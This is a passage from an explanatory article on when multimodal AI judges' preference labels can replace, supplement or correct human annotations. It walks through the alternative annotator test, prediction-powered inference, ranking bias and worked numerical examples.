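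Consistency is a poor sign of accuracy. When Pu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the same pairs four times, it scored 0.9 for consistency, where 1 would mean identical verdicts. But without criteria, it agreed with people on only 60.5% of understanding pairs and 54.7% of generation pairs.

### A related result from embedding models

Embedding models turn a text or picture into a list of numbers, so that software can measure how similar two items are. They offer a simpler view of how models relate one medium to another, though they don't judge responses. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 people two pairs of items, each item a word or an image, and asked which pair's members were more alike. Seven text models matched people's choices 57–69% of the time, and five multimodal models matched them 52–57% of the time.

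These ranges are not directly comparable, because the text models compared only words. The multimodal models did worst on words alone, where some fell below 50%, better on comparisons that mixed words and images (51.5–56.1%), and best on images (58.5–63.5%). Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to match pictures with text may make it less precise about words.

Noise in the human labels could explain most of the drop from images to mixed comparisons. Each image comparison had about ten human judgments on average, but each mixed comparison had only 1.4. On comparisons that two people had judged, they gave the same answer 52.8% of the time, barely more than chance (kappa 0.056). By the formulas for annotator noise, a model that matches the majority of nine such people 61% of the time would match a single person only about 55% of the time. This difference is close to the observed drop,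 even though the calculation assumes the model is equally good at both kinds of comparison.

### Which failures need more than one medium?

A judge that reads only text can also show order effects, invent details and make errors that persist over repeated votes. Other media may make these problems more common, but none of these results measures by how much. A text-only judge could also prefer the typical, favoring a familiar-sounding answer over a correct but unusual one.

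A judge comparing only text can't misread a picture, miss a flaw between frames, or prefer responses with pictures, though that last failure resembles the preference for longer answers. These failures don't require a mixed prompt. The cockroach and the cat come from a prompt that is only text, and the preference for pictures depends on the format of the responses. In each case, the judge has to relate text to something it sees or hears, wherever that material appears in the task.

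It is harder to tell whether a judge's reliance on the response text is a problem with combining modalities, because the judge might also accept a misquotation from a written document. Researchers could test this by replacing the magazine photograph with an accurate transcript of its cover. If the judge still missed a wrong date, the problem would be a general failure to check claims against the source. If it caught the error, the problem would be comparing text with an image.

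## When can AI labels stand in for human ones?

An AI judge that misreads some pictures can still be useful, because how closely it must agree with people depends on how its labels will be used. To replace an annotator, it has to match people about as well as another person would. A much weaker judge can estimate a win rate or rank systems if researchers have some human labels to correct its bias. Bias is least acceptable in training labels, because a model trained on them learns any error the judge makes consistently.

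### Replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* sets out a test for replacement. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of about 50 to 100 items. Researchers then take these steps:

1. Leave one annotator out. On each item, measure how well the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the left-out annotator's label matches them.
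2. Work out the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI labels. It is 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts.
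4. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and count the annotators the judge beats. It passes if it beats at least half.

Suppose three people and a judge choose between A and B on 100 pairs. The judge and the left-out annotator score differently only when they choose different responses and the other two people agree. Say the other two side with the judge on 15 such pairs and with the annotator on 12. The remaining 73 pairs count for both, so the shares are 88% and 85%:

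```
difference = 0.85 − 0.88 = −0.03
standard error ≈ 0.052
t = (−0.03 − 0.10) / 0.052 ≈ −2.5
```

The judge beats this annotator (p ≈ 0.007). If the 15 and the 12 were swapped, t would be about −1.3 and the judge would not beat the annotator. It would trail by 3 points, well within the allowance of 10, but 100 pairs are too few to establish that the true gap is also within the allowance.

Two of the ten datasets in the study use images, which only four of the six models tested could process. On pictures of skin lesions, which people had rated for five signs of melanoma, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o-mini beat two-thirds of them, so both passed. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o failed. Yet all four models' correlations with human ratings were between 0.67 and 0.73, so a small difference in correlation can separate a pass from a clear failure. All four passed on color features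 but struggled with the shape of the lesion. On the other dataset, where the task was to write short descriptions of abstract figures, only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed.

These models are from 2024, and neither image task involves choosing between two responses. The closest task was MT-Bench, where experts compared two text conversations, and no model passed.

### How much agreement replacement takes

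The test needs annotators who have each labelled many of the same items, which large preference datasets often lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and the mixed one. It repeats this many times on resampled items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha).

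For A-or-B pairs with balanced labels, this rule reduces to a simple threshold. Call human-human agreement a, and the judge's agreement with one person A. The human panel's alpha is 2a − 1. In the mixed panel, one of the three pairs of raters is still two people, and the other two pairs each include the judge, so alpha changes by (4/3)(A − a). The allowance is 0.2 × (1 − a). The judge therefore needs:

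```
A > a − 0.15 × (1 − a)
```

In *AVENUE*, people agreed with one another on 71.1% of pairs, so a judge would need to agree with them on about 66.8% to meet the threshold. Qwen3-Omni reached 67.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.2%, both too close to the threshold for 260 pairs to show that either judge is above it. The calculation works only on unfiltered pairs, because consensus filtering raises human agreement and therefore the threshold.

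Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model. For example, every judge passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on expert ratings of photo captions. The experts agreed so closely (alpha 0.87) that the rule allowed agreement to fall by only 0.013.

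One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, also has known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### When a pass means little

On five datasets of generated images, video and speech, human alpha was only 0.01 to 0.12, so low that a judge can pass by labeling at random. When a random judge replaces one of the three human raters, only one of the three pairs of raters still agrees beyond chance, so alpha drops to about a third of its original value. On the video dataset, where human alpha was 0.04, this is a drop of 0.027, and the rule allows 0.096.

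In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random judges start to pass the test when human alpha is below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which corresponds to 60% agreement on balanced pairs. Without written feedback, agreement among people on the non-text tasks in *Align Anything* was close to this limit. When agreement is below the limit, finding out why people disagree matters more than choosing between a human and an AI judge.

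A judge can also pass overall but fail for one demographic group. On a text dataset about safe conversation, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed in the Latinx group.

### Estimating a win rate

Developers often need an average over many items, such as how often people prefer a new model to an old one, and can manage without a reliable label on each item. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), as described in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), combines many AI ratings with a small number of human ones to estimate the average human rating. Its basic form is:

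```
estimate = judge's mean on all items
         + mean of (human − judge) on the items people labelled
```

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the new model on 58%. People label a random 200 of these and prefer the new model on 53%, while the judge prefers it on 59% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 6 points higher than the human rate on this sample, so subtracting 6 points from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 52%. Without the correction, the developer would report a figure that is probably wrong, 58%, with a margin of error of only about 1 point.

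The number of human labels this saves depends on the judge's agreement with people. Let a now be that agreement, n the number of human labels, and 1 and 0 the labels for a win and a loss. Assume both raters give each label half the time and AI labels are plentiful. The difference between the human and AI labels is 0 when they agree and +1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is 1 − a. A human label by itself has a variance of 0.25:

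```
human labels only:    variance = 0.25 / n
with the correction:  variance = (1 − a) / n
```

If a is below 75%, the correction makes the estimate less precise than using the 200 human labels alone. Giving the judge a weight λ fixes this:

```
estimate = λ × judge's mean on all items
         + mean of (human − λ × judge) on the items people labelled
```

The best weight is the correlation between the two labels. Both raters assign 1 to a fraction a/2 of the items, so the covariance is a/2 − 1/4. Dividing by the label variance of 1/4 gives a correlation of 2a − 1. With that weight, the variance of the estimate falls to a(1 − a)/n, which is never more than 0.25/n. The table shows how many ordinary human labels each human label is worth once the AI labels are added.

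| Judge's agreement with people | Without a weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.8 |

In the example, if the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, λ is 0.6 and the estimate becomes 52.4%. The margin of error is 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 using the human labels alone.

Judges that agree with people 70–80% of the time modestly reduce the number of human labels needed. In one set of tasks, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* reports intervals 85% as wide as those from human labels alone. Each human label then gives as much precision as about 1.4 labels used alone. On balanced pairs, a judge would need to agree with people about 76% of the time to achieve this.

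Disagreement among people also limits how much AI labels can reduce the need for human ones. Under the model in which all pairs are equally hard, even a judge that always picks the preferred answer can multiply the value of a human label by at most 1/(2 × (1 − h)), where h is human-human agreement. At the agreement rates in *Align Anything*, the limit is about 1.9 for text and 1.3 for generated video. For video, such a judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about a fifth.

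### Ranking systems

An AI judge can rank systems correctly even if it misscores many individual answers. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro and three people score answers from 0 to 5. The answers came from three systems, Gemini 2.5, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5, on 280 questions about text, audio, video and images. In all four modalities, the judge ranked the systems in the same order as the average human score did.

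The test was fairly easy because it included only three systems, the gaps between them were mostly wide, and the judge could see the correct answers. Huang and colleagues' comparison in *MSBench* is stronger evidence, since it covered 14 systems and the automatic ranking still correlated with the human one at 0.87.

The scores in the study by Shih and colleagues also show a possible bias. The judge, a Gemini model, scored Gemini 2.5 above the human average in every modality, by 0.27 points on average. It scored the other two systems 0.15 points below the human average. The paper describes the judge as slightly stricter than people, which is true only of its scores for those two systems. The judge may favor its own model family, or it may spread its scores more widely than people do, which would also widen the lead of Gemini 2.5, the system people rated highest. Gemini's lead was about 0.4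 points larger in the judge's scores than in the human ones, enough to change the ranking if people had slightly preferred another system.

The size of bias that reverses a ranking depends on how close the systems are. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on a share w of prompts. A judge agrees with them at rate a − b where they prefer X and a + b where they prefer Y, so b measures its bias against X. The judge then prefers X on this share of prompts:

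```
0.5 + (2a − 1) × (w − 0.5) − b
```

If people prefer system X to system Y on 60% of prompts and an AI judge agrees with them 70% of the time, a bias of just over 4 points toward Y reverses the result. If people prefer X on only 52% of prompts, a bias of 1 point is enough. AI labels alone can therefore rank systems when human preference between them is strong, but when it is close, each system needs human labels and a correction such as prediction-powered inference (PPI).

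### Supplying training labels

A judge's agreement with human annotators on a benchmark gives some indication of how well it selects responses. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces several responses and a judge picks one. Two models produced eight candidates for each prompt on four outside benchmarks, and seven judges chose among them in knockout tournaments. When GPT-5 was the judge, the image generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o's score rose from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a test of reasoning with pictures.

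The judges' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen responses at more than 0.8 for every task and model. With only seven judges, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.1. The consistency across tasks makes the result more convincing, but the tasks are not fully independent evidence because they all used the same seven judges.

Selection is also safer than training, because the judge only chooses among responses that a model has already written. In training, even random errors weaken the effect of the labels. If 70% of labels are right and each label has the same effect, the wrong 30% cancel out an equal number of right ones, leaving 40% of the effect that perfect labels would have. A larger dataset can make up for that loss, but not for a consistent bias.

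Human labels don't guarantee a useful reward model. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, UnifiedReward, which was trained on human preferences, beat the model it was built from by 9.4 points on text-to-image pairs but by only 1.4 points on reasoning.

The most direct check is to train two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with AI labels and one with human labels, and have people compare the results without knowing which is which. Agreement with human annotators is a poor substitute for this test, since in *MJ-Bench* training with feedback from the more accurate judge did not always produce the better generator. The raters need to be human because an AI judge that supplied the labels would probably prefer the model trained on them.

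### Raising agreement

Training the judge on human labels produces the largest measured gains. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained one model, MT-RL-Judge, on six yes-or-no tasks about images. The tasks covered whether a picture looks natural, makes sense, is technically sound, matches its text and is safe. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Wu, Kan and colleagues trained it with GRPO, which Park and colleagues also used, and rewarded it for correct labels and for following the required format.

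Macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" labels equal weight even if one is more common, rose from an average of 67.3 to 79.7 across the six tasks. But separate judges, each trained by reinforcement learning on one task, averaged 79.9, as did a single judge trained to imitate the labels on all six tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from having human labels for the task, whatever the training method.

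MT-RL-Judge, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had an advantage on pairs, a format that none of the judges had trained on. On safety pairs from *MJ-Bench*, it scored 82.2, compared with 73.1 for the untrained model and 49.4 for the judge trained to imitate labels. On whether an image matches its prompt, the score rose only from 59.4 to 60.6. A developer who trains a judge on single responses should therefore test it on pairs before using it to label preferences.

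Combining several judges can also help. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan et al., 2026) studied explanations from image classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts, such as "red beak". Three people compared each pair of explanations, and five small open judges scored each explanation from 1 to 9. On pairs where people had a clear preference, the sum of the five scores matched their choice 70.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the best single judge.

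Part of this gain probably comes from breaking ties. Single judges often gave two explanations the same score, which counted as a miss, while summed scores are rarely equal. A majority vote of the same five judges reached only 51.5%, and when the test included pairs that people had called ties, the summed scores reached 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for the best judge. The published percentages also imply that the 70.7% comes from 297 comparisons, so sampling error could account for much of the 7-point lead. Scoring each explanation separately also avoids order effects. When the same judges compared pairs directly, swapping the order changed between 17% and 33% of their answers.

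| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on human labels, same six tasks | macro-F1 | 67.3 | 79.7 |
| Same judge, unseen safety pairs | macro-F1 | 73.1 | 82.2 |
| Same judge, unseen prompt-matching pairs | macro-F1 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| Sum five judges' scores, clear preferences | agreement | 63.3% | 70.7% |
| Sum five judges' scores, ties included | agreement | 57.5% | 56.9% |
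| Combine several prompts | share of replacement tests passed | 37.3% | 41.3% |

The last row is from Omar and colleagues, who compared a plain prompt with a majority vote over three kinds of prompt. Adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the pass rate slightly, to 35.3%.

### Sending pairs to people

Researchers can also concentrate human labels on the types of item where the judge is weakest. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), the judge supports human evaluation by labeling every item, while people label a sample that includes more of the types on which AI ratings predict human ratings poorly.

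Using the judge's uncertainty to choose which pairs humans should label is risky. When a judge gives two responses similar scores, people often disagree about the pair too, as in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, so one more human label adds little. Human labels help more on pairs where people agree and the judge is often wrong, such as those where only one response contains a picture.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs to label for training: 4,000 with text answers, 3,000 with answers to questions about pictures, and 3,000 with generated videos. Some of the answers about pictures include a drawing. The developer first has three people label 300 random pairs from each task, which takes 2,700 labels. The last column below shows the result of applying the replacement threshold.

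| Task | People agree with one another | Judge agrees with one person | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Answers about pictures | 72% | 66% | 68% |
| Generated videos | 58% | 57% | 52% |

On text, the judge is 7 points above the threshold. Sampling error on 300 pairs is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the judge can label the remaining 3,700 pairs.

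The judge falls short overall on pictures. Because judges are known to favor responses with pictures, the developer had planned to check separately the pairs where only one response has a drawing. These make up 30% of the pairs, and the judge agrees with people on 48% of them, compared with 74% of the rest. If people agree with each other equally often on both kinds of pair, the judge narrowly passes on the rest. Of the pairs still to be labeled, the judge labels about 1,890, and three people label each of the 810 where only one response has a drawing, which takes 2,430 more human labels.

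On video, the judge is above the threshold, but this is weak evidence that its labels can replace human ones, because people agree with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (alpha is about 0.16). Having one person label each pair would not help, because a second person would disagree with 42% of the labels. The developer should hold these pairs back, ask annotators about motion, prompt adherence and appearance separately, and run another pilot. If people agree on motion but not on appearance, the judge needs to pass only on motion, and the dataset can record how votes split on appearance instead of a single winner.

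If the developer only wanted to know how often people prefer the new model, it could use PPI on all three tasks, even those where the judge can't replace an annotator. Each human label would count as about 1.4 labels on text, 1.1 on pictures and 1.02 on video, so the AI labels would add almost nothing on video. The best way to estimate one win rate over the whole dataset is to divide the human labels among tasks in proportion to each task's number of pairs times √(a(1 − a)), where a is the judge's agreement with people. That gives 37% to text, 31% to pictures and 32% to video, which is close to the tasks' shares of the dataset.
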